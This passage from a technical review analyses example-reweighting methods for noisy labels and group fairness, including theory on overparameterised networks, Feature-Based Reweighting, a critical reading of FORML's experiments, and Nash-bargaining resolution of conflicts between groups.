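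where $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ the target and $q_i$ the weight. Whatever the weights are, the change is a combination of the input vectors, so the parameters can only move within the space that those vectors span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits every example perfectly. Any weighting that drives the training loss to zero therefore ends at that point, and the weights affect only the route and the speed.

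Suppose two examples have inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, and both should have the target 1, but an annotator has given the second one 0. A model that starts at zero and fits both examples ends at $(1,-1,0)$, so it has memorised the wrong label. If the correct example has weight 0.999 and the mislabelled one has weight 0.001, the model still ends at the same point. With a step size of 0.1, however, the slowest part of the remaining error takes about 6,900 steps to halve, compared with 36 steps for equal weights. If the mislabelled example has a weight of exactly zero, the model stops at $(1,0,0)$ and correctly predicts 1 for that example.

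Zhai and colleagues extend the result to wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The gap between the predictions of the weighted and unweighted networks is at most proportional to $1/\text{width}^{1/4}$, so making the network 16 times as wide halves the bound. In classification with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but for linear models their direction converges to the classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, whatever the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) had already analysed this case for fixed weights. A small L2 penalty does not help either, because if the training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

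The argument makes the strong assumptions that each weight settles at a constant value above zero, that the network is linear or very wide, and that training continues until the model fits all the training data. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting can be useful on easy tasks if training stops early, but they cite benchmarks on real applications where it still did not help significantly.

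Their conclusion seems to be a bigger problem for rare classes than for wrong labels. A rare example has a correct label that the model should fit, so the method can only change its weight relative to common examples, and that ratio stops mattering once the model fits every example. A mislabelled example should get no weight, and the theorem does not cover weights of zero. The alignment score can give it zero weight every time it appears in a batch, and then the network has no direct reason to memorise it.

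Reweighting can still help a rare class before the network has fitted all the data. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all four at a similar pace and did well on them by step 70. In a simplified model of training, they prove that if the common classes are $R$ times as large as the rare ones, ordinary training takes $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn the last distinction as the first. Weights based on the square root of class size keep this ratio below $\sqrt{2}$, though training ends at the same solution with or without them. For $R = 10$, the ratio is 3.2 without weights and 1.13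 with them.

This may explain why Ren and colleagues saw such large gains on MNIST. Their step size of 0.001 was small, and after 8,000 steps the networks may still have been at a stage of training where example weights matter. They did not report whether the training loss had reached zero.

### Three phases of filtering

Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, reply to Zhai and colleagues that two features of the trusted-set approach fall outside the objection. The weights of mislabelled examples can go to zero, and the trusted set keeps influencing training. They analyse a binary problem with labels $+1$ and $-1$ and squared loss. Every example has a weight between 0 and 1 that carries over from step to step, starting at one half. Write $u_i$ for the model's output on training example $i$ minus its label, $u_j^v$ for the same difference on a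 trusted example, and $K$ for the dot product of the gradients of the model's output on two inputs. To a first approximation, the weight changes by

$$\beta \, u_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} K(x_i, x_j^v)\, u_j^v,$$

where $\beta$ is the product of the two step sizes. Values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. Apart from its scale, this is the alignment score split into the error on the training example, the similarity of the two inputs and the error on the trusted example.

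Their theorem divides training into three phases.

The early phase starts with a network output of zero, so each error is minus the label. The theorem assumes that $K$ is above some constant $\gamma$ for two inputs of the same class and below $-\gamma$ for inputs of different classes. Every trusted example then pushes a training example's weight up if its label is right and down if it is wrong. With $m = 10$ trusted examples, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, each weight moves by at least about $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.05$ per step. The theorem guarantees that all weights reach 0 or 1 by step $1 + 1/(m\beta\gamma) = 21$.

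In the filtering phase, the mislabelled examples have no weight, so the network learns only from correct labels. Its predictions for the mislabelled examples move towards their true classes and away from the wrong labels, which increases the errors on these examples and keeps their scores negative. Meanwhile, the errors on the trusted set shrink.

**Post-filtering phase.** The change in every weight has the network's errors on the trusted set as a factor, so it shrinks as the network fits that set. Eventually the change is smaller than the approximation error. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the weights of mislabelled examples stay at zero, though it does not prove that the filter fails. In an experiment with two MNIST digits, the weights of the mislabelled images drifted slightly above zero and changed slowly, which Zhang and colleagues say can lead to overfitting.

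The proof assumes a very wide network, a small step size for the model and a much larger one for the weights. The weights then reach 0 or 1 before the model has learned much, so the filter depends on an untrained network separating the classes well, which is a demanding condition for photographs. Zhang and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough: similarities within a class must exceed a common threshold and similarities between classes must fall below it, provided the trusted errors nearly cancel out. They checked this condition on two MNIST digits.

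The theorem also describes an algorithm related to the 2018 one, not the same one, since Ren and colleagues reset the weights at every step and divide them by their sum. In the post-filtering phase, these differences could help or hurt. Dividing by the sum turns tiny, unreliable scores into full-sized weights, and resetting means that an example doesn't keep an earlier weight of zero. But with cross-entropy loss, the error on a trusted label shrinks without ever changing sign, so a small score may still have the right sign. This could be why the reweighted network held its accuracy for 80,000 steps, although neither paper tests this explanation.

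### Comparing features instead of gradients

If the signal fades because the trusted errors shrink, one remedy is to leave those errors out, as Zhang and colleagues do in Feature-Based Reweighting (FBR). FBR also avoids differentiating through a training step. It replaces gradients with the network's features, the numbers that enter its last layer. It subtracts the trusted set's average feature vector, takes the dot product of a training image's features with those of every trusted image, and averages the results by class. It then subtracts the second-highest class average from each average, so that only the most similar class stays positive. Trusted images with the same label as the training image count toward its weight, and those with other labels count against it with a smaller factor.

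Suppose there is one trusted image each of a cat, a dog and a car, and a training image has similarities of 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4 to them. Subtracting the second-highest value leaves 0.8, 0 and −0.2. The total for a label is its own value minus half the sum of the other two. If the image is labelled "cat", the total is $0.8 - \tfrac12(0 - 0.2) = 0.9$ and its weight rises. If it is labelled "dog" or "car", the total is −0.3 or −0.6 and its weight falls. The published formula subtracts the total from the weight, which would have the opposite effect. This is presumably a misprint, because the reported weights rise for correctly labelled images. Images that resemble two classes are harder to handle, because similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.9 would raise the weight whether the label was "cat" or "dog".

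The table compares FBR with ordinary training, Meta-Weight-Net, and FINE, an earlier method that selects examples whose labels look correct. The network is a ResNet-34, and FBR uses 2,000 clean images. In the rows for similar classes, each wrong label names a related class, such as "dog" for a cat.

| | Ordinary training | FINE | Meta-Weight-Net, final | Meta-Weight-Net, best | FBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
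| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 87.0 | 91.0 | 85.8 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 78.2 | 87.3 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% similar classes | 85.0 | 89.5 | 77.8 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 58.7 | 70.3 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 42.5 | 64.2 | 46.5 | 58.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% similar classes | 42.7 | 61.7 | 45.3 | 53.4 | 73.2 |

FBR was best in five of the six rows. Its largest lead was 11.5 points over FINE, on CIFAR-100 with labels flipped between similar classes. Part of this advantage may come from FBR's clean images, which FINE doesn't use. Meta-Weight-Net ended training 4.5 to 11.7 points below its peak, much as Lin and colleagues found. A version of FBR that kept the gradient similarities did no better overall than the one with features, and the two were within a point in every row. This suggests that the exact gradients matter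 less than comparing each image and its label with trusted examples. On CIFAR-100N, where the errors come from human annotators, FBR reached 64.7% and the best rival 61.2%. On Clothing1M, FBR reached 74.2%, close to Meta-Weight-Net's 73.7%.

All these methods discard information, because the network learns nothing from a mislabelled image with no weight, even though the image itself is sound. Lin and colleagues instead use clean data to correct the labels. They train a small network on the clean images to predict an image's true label from its features and probable noisy label, apply it to the training set, and continue training the classifier on the corrected labels. To limit the damage from bad corrections, they average the new labels with the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform flips, final accuracy was 88.7%, 16 points above Meta-Weight-Net in the same test. On Clothing1M, accuracy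 reached 80.2%, or 78.2% with only a tenth of the clean images. Each pass through Clothing1M took 0.55 hours on average, compared with 3.0 and 3.5 hours for two methods that use a look-ahead step.

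## A fairness measure as the target

The methods so far are all designed to lower the average loss on the trusted set, but the alignment score can be computed for any target objective $G$ that has a gradient with respect to the model's parameters. To pursue fairness, researchers replace the average trusted loss with a combination of the losses of different groups and keep the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

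### Three ways to combine the groups' losses

Suppose the trusted set contains $K$ groups, and $L_k(\theta)$ is the model's average loss on the trusted examples of group $k$. Zeng and colleagues write the target objective as

$$G(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k L_k(\theta),$$

where the coefficients $\beta_k$ express the notion of fairness. The alignment score then splits in the same way:

$$s_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k \, s_{i,k}, \qquad s_{i,k} = \nabla L_k(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla f_i(\theta_t).$$

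The number $s_{i,k}$ measures how much a small step on training example $i$ would lower the loss of group $k$. Three choices of coefficients are common.

The average target gives every group the coefficient $1/K$. This is the method of Ren et al. with a trusted set that has the same number of examples from each group. If the set had 90 examples from group A and 10 from group B, the plain average over examples would use coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, and the weights would mostly benefit group A.

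The gap target is the largest group loss minus the smallest. Its coefficients are 1 for the group with the largest loss, −1 for the group with the smallest, and 0 for every other group. FORML, the method of Yan and colleagues, uses this target.

The worst-group target uses only the largest group loss, with a coefficient of 1. Zeng and colleagues call this version Meta-gDRO, after Group DRO, which minimises the same quantity directly on the training data.

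A small example shows how differently the three targets weight the same batch. Suppose group A's loss has gradient $(1, 0)$ and group B's loss, which is higher, has gradient $(-0.5, 1)$. The batch has three training examples, X, Y and Z. The target gradients are $(0.25, 0.5)$ for the average, $(-0.5, 1) - (1, 0) = (-1.5, 1)$ for the gap and $(-0.5, 1)$ for the worst group. As in the 2018 algorithm, negative scores are set to zero and the rest are divided by their sum.

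| Example | Gradient | Score with A | Score with B | Weight, average target | Weight, gap target | Weight, worst-group target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0.2) | 1 | −0.3 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | (−0.4, 1) | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Z | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The next table gives the first-order change in each group's loss after a step with these weights, per unit of step size. With a step size of 0.1, the changes would be a tenth as large.

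| | Equal weights | Average target | Gap target | Worst-group target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of A | −0.367 | −0.360 | +0.323 | +0.084 |
| Loss of B | −0.517 | −0.565 | −1.153 | −1.007 |
| Loss of B minus loss of A | −0.150 | −0.205 | −1.476 | −1.091 |

The average target lowers both groups' losses. The gap target narrows the gap fastest, but more than a fifth of the narrowing (0.323 of 1.476) comes from making the model worse for group A. The worst-group target also harms A here, but only as a side effect of giving Y a large weight. Z is the only example that helps both groups, and the gap target gives it almost no weight because it helps A nearly as much as it helps B.

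The gap target can give weight to a training example even when a step on it would raise the loss of both groups. An example with the gradient $(-0.5, -0.45)$ has a score of −0.5 with A and −0.2 with B, so a step on it would raise both losses. Its score under the gap target is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, which is positive because the step would raise A's loss more than B's. The other two targets would give this example no weight.

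Zeng and colleagues extend the lemma of Ren and colleagues to these targets, showing that for any fixed coefficients, the combined loss does not rise from one step to the next if the step size is small enough. Their limit on the step size is too large, like the 2018 limit, because it keeps the extra factor of $n$ from that proof. The result also doesn't cover changing coefficients. For the gap and worst-group targets, the coefficients change whenever the ranking of the groups changes, and a step can lower the combination with the old coefficients while the true gap widens. For example, if A's loss is 1.00 and B's is 1.10, a step of size 0.25 with the gap weights above takes A to about 1.08 and B to about 0.81. The old combination, B minus A, falls from 0.10 to −0.27, but the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.27.

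### Why a rate needs a smooth substitute

A developer who wants equal opportunity might prefer to replace $G$ with the true positive rate disparity (TPRD) itself. But Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that gradient methods cannot optimise such rates, because these rates consist of indicator functions, which are 1 if the model's output is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

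The model approves 12 of the 20 people in the lender's group B who would repay, so the group's true positive rate is 60%. Suppose one of the other eight has a predicted repayment probability of 0.45, and the lender approves anyone at 0.5 or above. Raising that probability to 0.49 leaves the rate at 60%, while raising it to 0.5 lifts the rate to 65%. The rate is flat except at such jumps, where it has no derivative. With a target gradient of zero, every alignment score would be zero and no example would get any weight.

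The usual substitute is the average loss on each group's positives. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) treats equal opportunity as met when these averages are equal across groups. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the average is the false negative rate, and equal false negative rates mean equal true positive rates. Replacing this 0/1 loss with cross-entropy makes the average differentiable. Yan and colleagues adapt their target from this line of work.

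The cross-entropy substitute and the true positive rate can give different answers about which group is worse off. Suppose four positives in group A have predicted probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, and four in group B all have 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rate is 50% in A and 100% in B, so A is worse off. But the average cross-entropy loss is 0.45 in A and 0.60 in B, so the gap target would put more weight on examples that help B.

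*Component-Based Fairness in Face Attribute Classification with Bayesian Network-informed Meta Learning* (Liu, Zong et al., 2025), a successor to FORML, uses a measure closer to the rate, the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities among the positives. In the example, the averages are 0.675 for A and 0.55 for B, which still ranks the groups wrongly. Replacing each probability $p$ with $1/(1+e^{-50(p-0.5)})$, a steep S-shaped curve centred on the threshold, gives averages of 0.54 for A and 0.92 for B, close to the true rates. However, the curve is almost flat away from the threshold, so people whom the model confidently approves or refuses hardly affect the gradient.

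Disparate impact compares the groups' rates of positive predictions. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025), models trained with constraints on smooth substitutes for this measure also often ended far from the intended limit. Steeper substitutes, with a scale factor of 50, matched the limit closely. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) adds that unbounded substitutes tend to differ more from the true measure. Cross-entropy is unbounded, and a single positive example with a predicted probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, which can dominate a small group's average.

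Cotter and colleagues use the smooth version of the rate only in the part of the calculation that needs a gradient, and the true rate everywhere else. A reweighting method could likewise pick the best and worst groups by their measured rates and then differentiate their losses, which would fix the ranking error in the example. A search that needs no gradient can also score each candidate set of weights by the fairness measure itself, but it has to train a model for every candidate. Saini and Hernandez (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, found weights with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates. The benefit depended strongly on the objective and was most consistent for demographic parity.

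### Which data need group labels

The alignment score depends on group membership only through the target gradient. Computing $\nabla L_k$ requires the sensitive attribute of each trusted example, while the training gradient $\nabla f_i$ requires only an input and a label. A bank could therefore ask a few hundred volunteers for their race or sex and leave the attribute out of its main records. Zeng and colleagues count this as an advantage because collecting sensitive attributes raises ethical concerns.

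Methods that set one weight per group lack this advantage because they need to know the group of every training example. FairBatch changes how often each group appears in a training batch, and *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) learns a weight for each group and can target any of seven measures of unfairness. But these methods learn only a handful of numbers, whereas FORML learns one for each training example.

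### FORML step by step

FORML stands for Fairness Optimized Reweighting via Meta-Learning. Yan and colleagues presented it in a short talk at a workshop of ICML 2022, a machine-learning conference. Unlike the 2018 algorithm, it stores a number $u_i$ for each training example throughout training. This number may be negative. One step works as follows.

1. Draw a training batch and a trusted batch, with a minimum number of trusted examples from each group.
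2. Turn the stored numbers of the batch into example weights with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{u_i} / \sum_j e^{u_j}$.
3. Take the look-ahead step with these weights, $\tilde\theta = \theta_t - \alpha \sum_i p_i \nabla f_i(\theta_t)$.
4. Run the trusted batch through the model at $\tilde\theta$ and calculate the fairness target $G(\tilde\theta)$.
5. Differentiate $G(\tilde\theta)$ with respect to each $u_i$, and move $u_i$ against the derivative with step size $\eta$.
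6. Calculate new weights from the updated numbers and use them to update the original parameters $\theta_t$.

The softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one, so FORML needs neither the cut-off at zero nor the separate division. It also changes what an example must do to gain weight. Raising $u_k$ raises $p_k$ and lowers all the other weights in the batch:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial u_k} = p_i\,(\mathbb{1}[i=k] - p_k),$$

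where $\mathbb{1}[i=k]$ is 1 if $i$ and $k$ are the same example and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial G(\tilde\theta)}{\partial u_k} = -\alpha \sum_i s_i \, p_i\,(\mathbb{1}[i=k] - p_k) = -\alpha\, p_k \Big( s_k - \sum_i p_i s_i \Big),$$

with $s_i = \nabla G(\tilde\theta) \cdot \nabla f_i(\theta_t)$. The update therefore adds

$$\eta\,\alpha\, p_k \Big( s_k - \sum_i p_i s_i \Big)$$

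to $u_k$. As Du and colleagues found for methods that normalise inside the look-ahead step, an example gains only if its score exceeds the weighted average of the batch.

In the batch of X, Y and Z, the scores under the gap target are −1.3, 1.6 and 0.15. With equal weights, their average is 0.15, so Z's stored number stays the same, while Y's rises and X's falls by the same amount. If $\eta\alpha = 1$, the new weights are 0.19, 0.50 and 0.31. A step with these weights lowers A's loss by 0.145 per unit of step size and B's by 0.744. A's loss falls here, though it rose with the same target under the 2018 rule, because X keeps some of its weight. The stored numbers carry over, so X would lose more weight each time it appeared in a similar batch.

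The calculation used the target gradient at the current parameters. FORML uses the gradient at the look-ahead point, which differs from the current parameters because FORML's weights do not start from zero. This can change which example gains weight when two groups have nearly equal losses. Suppose A's loss is 1.00 and B's is 1.01, and the look-ahead step has size 0.1 with equal weights. The step lowers A's loss to about 0.963 and B's to about 0.958. A now has the higher loss, so the target gradient flips from $(-1.5, 1)$ to $(1.5, -1)$, and X gains weight instead of Y.

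Softmax weights never reach zero. If the stored numbers settle, FORML is therefore covered by Zhai and colleagues' result that a wide enough network which fits all its training data ends up nearly the same with or without weights. Liu and colleagues also use softmax, but they first divide the stored numbers by a temperature. A temperature below 1 makes the weights more unequal, but they remain above zero.

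### How far the weights can move

The formula for the update also shows how fast FORML's weights change, and with the published settings the answer is very slowly. In the experiment on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the batch size is 256, both step sizes are 0.001 and training makes 10 passes through the data. Starting from equal weights, each appearance of an example changes its stored number by

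$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.001}{256}\,\Big(s_k - \sum_i p_i s_i\Big) \approx 4 \times 10^{-9}\,\Big(s_k - \sum_i p_i s_i\Big).$$

An example would need a score about 250,000 above the batch average on every pass to end training with a weight 1% above the average. If the two gradients each had a length of 10, the score could not exceed 100. With these settings, the weights would stay almost equal.

The calculation follows the printed algorithm, whose look-ahead is a plain gradient step. The model was trained with Adam, and if the software also differentiated through an Adam step, the changes could be much larger. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the step sizes start at 0.1, and an example could gain 10% in weight by leading its batch by about 20 throughout the first 60 passes. That is more plausible, but the adjustment is still gentle.

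### Classes in place of groups

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no sensitive attribute, so Yan and colleagues treat the class label as the group in their experiments on these datasets. The true positive rate of a group is then the model's accuracy on that class, TPRD is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst classes, and the maximum false negative rate is the error rate on the worst class. All classes have the same number of images, so weights based on class size would change nothing.

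They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, for 200 passes and held out 5,000 images as the trusted set. The table gives averages over 30 runs, in per cent, with standard errors, which estimate how much an average would vary by chance. Label Bias is an earlier method that adjusts the weights after each pass according to fairness violations on the training data. Meta-Weight-Net is the loss-based method of Shu and colleagues, and its trusted loss does not include fairness.

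| | TPRD | Maximum false negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.79 ± 0.14 | 10.80 ± 0.14 | 95.25 ± 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, Label Bias | 8.68 ± 0.15 | 10.73 ± 0.14 | 95.21 ± 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, Meta-Weight-Net | 9.0 ± 0.15 | 11.17 ± 0.14 | 95.10 ± 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, FORML | 7.97 ± 0.12 | 10.36 ± 0.17 | 95.20 ± 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 46.27 ± 0.46 | 49.29 ± 0.43 | 77.80 ± 0.06 |
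| CIFAR-100, Label Bias | 45.87 ± 0.52 | 49.17 ± 0.46 | 77.73 ± 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100, Meta-Weight-Net | 45.83 ± 0.46 | 49.13 ± 0.45 | 77.62 ± 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100, FORML | 45.17 ± 0.35 | 48.80 ± 0.32 | 77.51 ± 0.08 |

The fall in TPRD on CIFAR-10 is small, but it is more than four times the standard error of the difference. On CIFAR-100, TPRD fell by 1.1 points, about 1.9 standard errors, and accuracy fell by 0.29 points, about 2.9 standard errors. The evidence that FORML lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowered TPRD.

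In Yan and colleagues' experiments, FORML narrowed the gap between classes partly by making the best class worse, although they write that it helps the worst group instead of sacrificing the best one. TPRD is the maximum false negative rate minus the minimum, so subtracting it from the worst class's error rate gives the best class's. On CIFAR-10 the best class's error rate was $10.80 - 8.79 = 2.01\%$ with ordinary training and $10.36 - 7.97 = 2.39\%$ with FORML. The worst class improved by 0.44 points and the best class worsened by 0.38, so the best class accounted for nearly half of the narrowing. On CIFAR-100 the worst class improved by 0.49 points and the best worsened by 0.61. The earlier two-group example showed the same effect of targeting the gap.

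### Faces and crime rates

The experiment closest to fairness in the ordinary sense uses CelebA. A ResNet-18 predicts whether a photograph is labeled "attractive", and the sensitive attribute is gender. The results are averages over five runs, from the revised version of July 2022.

| | TPRD | Maximum false negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.91 ± 1.67 | 36.51 ± 1.78 | 81.72 ± 0.04 |
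| Weights from group size | 23.44 ± 1.71 | 34.68 ± 1.79 | 81.71 ± 0.10 |
| Label Bias | 24.63 ± 1.62 | 36.94 ± 2.63 | 81.91 ± 0.07 |
| FORML | 18.70 ± 2.73 | 25.78 ± 3.87 | 80.07 ± 1.06 |

FORML narrowed the gap by 6.2 points, or about a quarter, and lowered the maximum false negative rate by 10.7 points. With five runs, the first difference is 1.9 standard errors and the second is 2.5. The ablation experiments in the appendix appear to repeat the same set-up, and they gave a TPRD of 20.41 ± 3.34 in one case and 18.91 ± 1.16 in another, with maximum false negative rates of 33.89 and 28.57. The gap probably did narrow, but by an uncertain amount, and the gain for the worse-off group could be anywhere from 3 to 11 points.

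Here the gap narrowed without raising the better-off group's false negative rate, which also fell, from 11.6% to 7.1%. But overall accuracy fell too, so the model must have made more mistakes on people not labeled attractive. If the test set has the same share of positives as the training set, 51.4%, the false positive rate rose by at least 8 points. The model classified more men and more women as attractive. TPRD does not count false positives, so a model that classified everyone as attractive would have a TPRD of zero. The paper does not compare FORML with lowering the ordinary model's decision threshold, which would also have raised both true positive rates and takes much less computation.

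The ablations raise a more basic doubt about whether the weights produced the gain. Yan and colleagues reversed the sign of the weight update, so that every example that would have gained weight lost it. If the weights were closing the gap, the reversal should have widened it. TPRD was 20.45 ± 2.44 with the reversal and 20.41 ± 3.34 without it. According to the appendix, the main experiments reversed the sign of the look-ahead step, which the printed algorithm does not do. By the derivation above, a single reversal makes the method favour the examples that widen the gap. One of the two variants must therefore push the weights in the wrong direction, yet their TPRDs were nearly identical, as they would be if the weights had hardly moved.

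Other differences between the runs could account for some of the gain. Yan and colleagues took FORML's model from the last pass, because FORML had already used the validation set for training. For each of the other methods, they took the model from the pass with the highest validation accuracy. A model chosen for accuracy can easily differ from the last-pass model in how often it predicts the positive class.

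Another ablation replaced the fairness target with plain cross-entropy on the trusted set. TPRD was 24.70 ± 2.74, about the same as with ordinary training, while the fairness target gave 20.41 ± 3.34. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of target matters, but the difference is about one standard error.

The label is also a problem because, as Liu and colleagues point out in their work on the same task, "attractive" is a subjective judgement that reflects social biases. Equal true positive rates mean that the model agrees equally often with the annotators' positive judgements of men and women, whatever prejudices shaped those judgements. On a second CelebA task, with "young" as the label and pale skin as the attribute, the gap was small to begin with, and TPRD went from 2.64 ± 0.46 to 2.51 ± 0.43.

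Yan and colleagues also trained a linear model to predict which communities in the United States have a high rate of violent crime, with the communities grouped by the white share of the population. The fairness measure was the gap between groups in the false positive rate, the share of low-crime communities that the model wrongly flags. Over ten runs the gap fell from 50.54 ± 2.83 to 46.73 ± 2.03 at the same accuracy, a drop of about one standard error. FORML had the smallest gap of the six methods, but with all six the worst-off group still had a false positive rate of nearly 50%. Zeng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues later reran FORML, with mixed results.

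### Wrong labels and a trimmed dataset

Yan and colleagues also tested FORML on mislabeled data. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the MNIST training images to "2" and again treated each digit as a group. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| | TPRD | Maximum false negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, correct labels | 3.26 ± 0.27 | 4.06 ± 0.27 | 97.85 ± 0.07 |
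| Ordinary training | 13.84 ± 0.58 | 15.18 ± 0.59 | 92.51 ± 0.26 |
| Label Bias | 10.78 ± 0.76 | 11.87 ± 0.77 | 94.54 ± 0.21 |
| FORML, trusted set with wrong labels | 6.93 ± 0.79 | 8.22 ± 0.83 | 95.90 ± 0.21 |
| FORML, clean trusted set | 5.56 ± 0.16 | 6.73 ± 0.43 | 96.27 ± 0.16 |

These are by far the largest gains in the paper relative to their errors, but they are confounded by early stopping. FORML's test results are from the point in training where validation accuracy was highest, while ordinary training and Label Bias had no validation set and could not stop early in this way. Early stopping alone can recover much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. This could also explain why FORML did nearly as well with a trusted set drawn from the corrupted data, where a fifth of the labels were wrong.

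Yan and colleagues compare the average loss on images labelled "2" with the average loss on the rest to show that the weights had an effect. The ratio was 2.9 with ordinary training and 2.61 with FORML, and they conclude that FORML probably fits the wrong labels less. That conclusion follows only if the losses already include the example weights. A network that fits the wrong labels less has a higher unweighted loss on them, so the unweighted ratio should have gone up.

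In the last experiment, Yan and colleagues used the weights to choose which data to delete. They trained with FORML on CIFAR-100, kept a running average of each image's weight multiplied by its loss, and removed the 5,000 images with the lowest averages. They then trained a new network on the remaining 45,000 images without reweighting. Over five runs, its TPRD was 43.8 ± 0.52, compared with 46.0 ± 0.85 for the full dataset and 46.8 ± 0.33 after removing 5,000 images at random. Accuracy was 77.50%, compared with 77.74% for the full dataset.

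FORML itself had a TPRD of 46.4 ± 0.54, no better than ordinary training, so deleting the images mattered more than the weighted training that identified them. Yan and colleagues suggest that the deleted images were erroneous or harmful to fairness. But a mislabelled image usually has a high loss, and it would be among the lowest averages only if its weight were very small. If the weights stayed close to equal, the rule deleted the images that the network found easiest. Most of these would come from classes it already handled well, so deleting them would shift training towards the harder classes. The paper does not compare this rule with deleting the images that have the lowest unweighted loss, which would distinguish the two explanations.

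## Conflicts between groups over the example weights

In the example of X, Y and Z, the gap and worst-group targets both led to weights that lowered B's loss but raised A's. Zeng and colleagues argue that such conflicts are the main reason fairness targets give erratic results. They propose resolving the conflicts early in training with a rule from bargaining theory before pursuing the fairness target.

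### When a weight update works against a group

Write $h_k$ for the hypergradient of group $k$'s trusted loss $L_k$. At zero weights, its entry for example $i$ is $-\alpha s_{i,k}$. A target with coefficients $\beta_k$ combines the groups' hypergradients into

$$d = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k h_k,$$

and the algorithm moves the weights against $d$. To first order, the loss of group $k$ then falls at the rate $h_k \cdot d$. A group conflict exists if

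$$h_k \cdot d < 0 \quad \text{for at least one group } k.$$

In the earlier example, the scores of X, Y and Z are $(1, -0.4, 0.5)$ with A and $(-0.3, 1.2, 0.65)$ with B. Leaving out the factor $\alpha^2$, A's hypergradient has a dot product of 1.41 with itself and −0.455 with B's, and B's has a dot product of 1.95 with itself. The worst-group target is $d = h_B$, so A's product with $d$ is −0.455 and there is a conflict. The gap target is $d = h_B - h_A$, so A's product is $-0.455 - 1.41 = -1.87$, again a conflict. The average target gives products of 0.48 for A and 0.75 for B, so there is no conflict even though the two hypergradients have a negative dot product with each other.

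The gap target is especially prone to conflict because it subtracts the better-off group's loss. With two groups, it avoids a conflict with the better-off group A only if $h_A \cdot h_B > h_A \cdot h_A$. This requires B's hypergradient to be longer than A's and to point in much the same direction.

Zeng and colleagues report that after several passes through real data, in most later passes, fewer than 3% of the combined hypergradients agreed with every group. They do not name the dataset or the target, and their more detailed counts differ a lot between targets. In 1,275 batches from the first 15 passes through Communities and Crime, the dataset on violent crime that Yan and colleagues also used, the combined direction agreed with every group in 59.5% of batches with the average target, 28.6% with the worst-group target and none with the gap target. On Bank Telemarketing, the shares were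 60.3%, 21.0% and zero. The 3% figure fits the gap target from the start and the other two only later in training, if at all.

### How the three targets fail in a simulation

To study the problem without the randomness of real training, Zeng and colleagues used two loss functions, one per group, that depend on the same two parameters. There are no training examples, so the simulation tests ways of combining gradients, not ways of weighting examples. Each method ran for 1,000 steps from six starting points. A good run ends with the two losses equal and the model on the Pareto front, where no change lowers one group's loss without raising the other's.

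With all three targets, some runs stopped short of the Pareto front. With the average target, the group that dominated the update tended to alternate. The gap target often moved the model in a direction that was worse for one group. The worst-group target used only the group that was doing worse at the time, so the update direction switched back and forth and progress towards the front stalled.

Some conflict late in training is unavoidable, because no small step helps every group once the model reaches the Pareto front. A low rate of agreement late in training may therefore mean that the model has reached the front. The rates from the first 15 passes are better evidence of a fault, because a direction that helped every group still existed in 76% to 84% of the batches on Communities and Crime.

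### Bargaining over the direction

In John Nash's bargaining problem (1950), players must agree on one outcome from a set, and each gets a fixed disagreement payoff if they fail. Nash's solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over their disagreement payoffs. Nash-MTL had already applied this solution to multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks. Zeng and colleagues treat the groups as the players, the direction $d$ as the outcome, and no update as the result of disagreement. The software finds the solution by solving a small set of equations at each step.

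The utility of group $k$ is $u_k(d) = h_k \cdot d$, the rate at which its loss falls. Among directions of limited length that give every group a positive utility, the rule chooses the one that maximises

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} h_k \cdot d.$$

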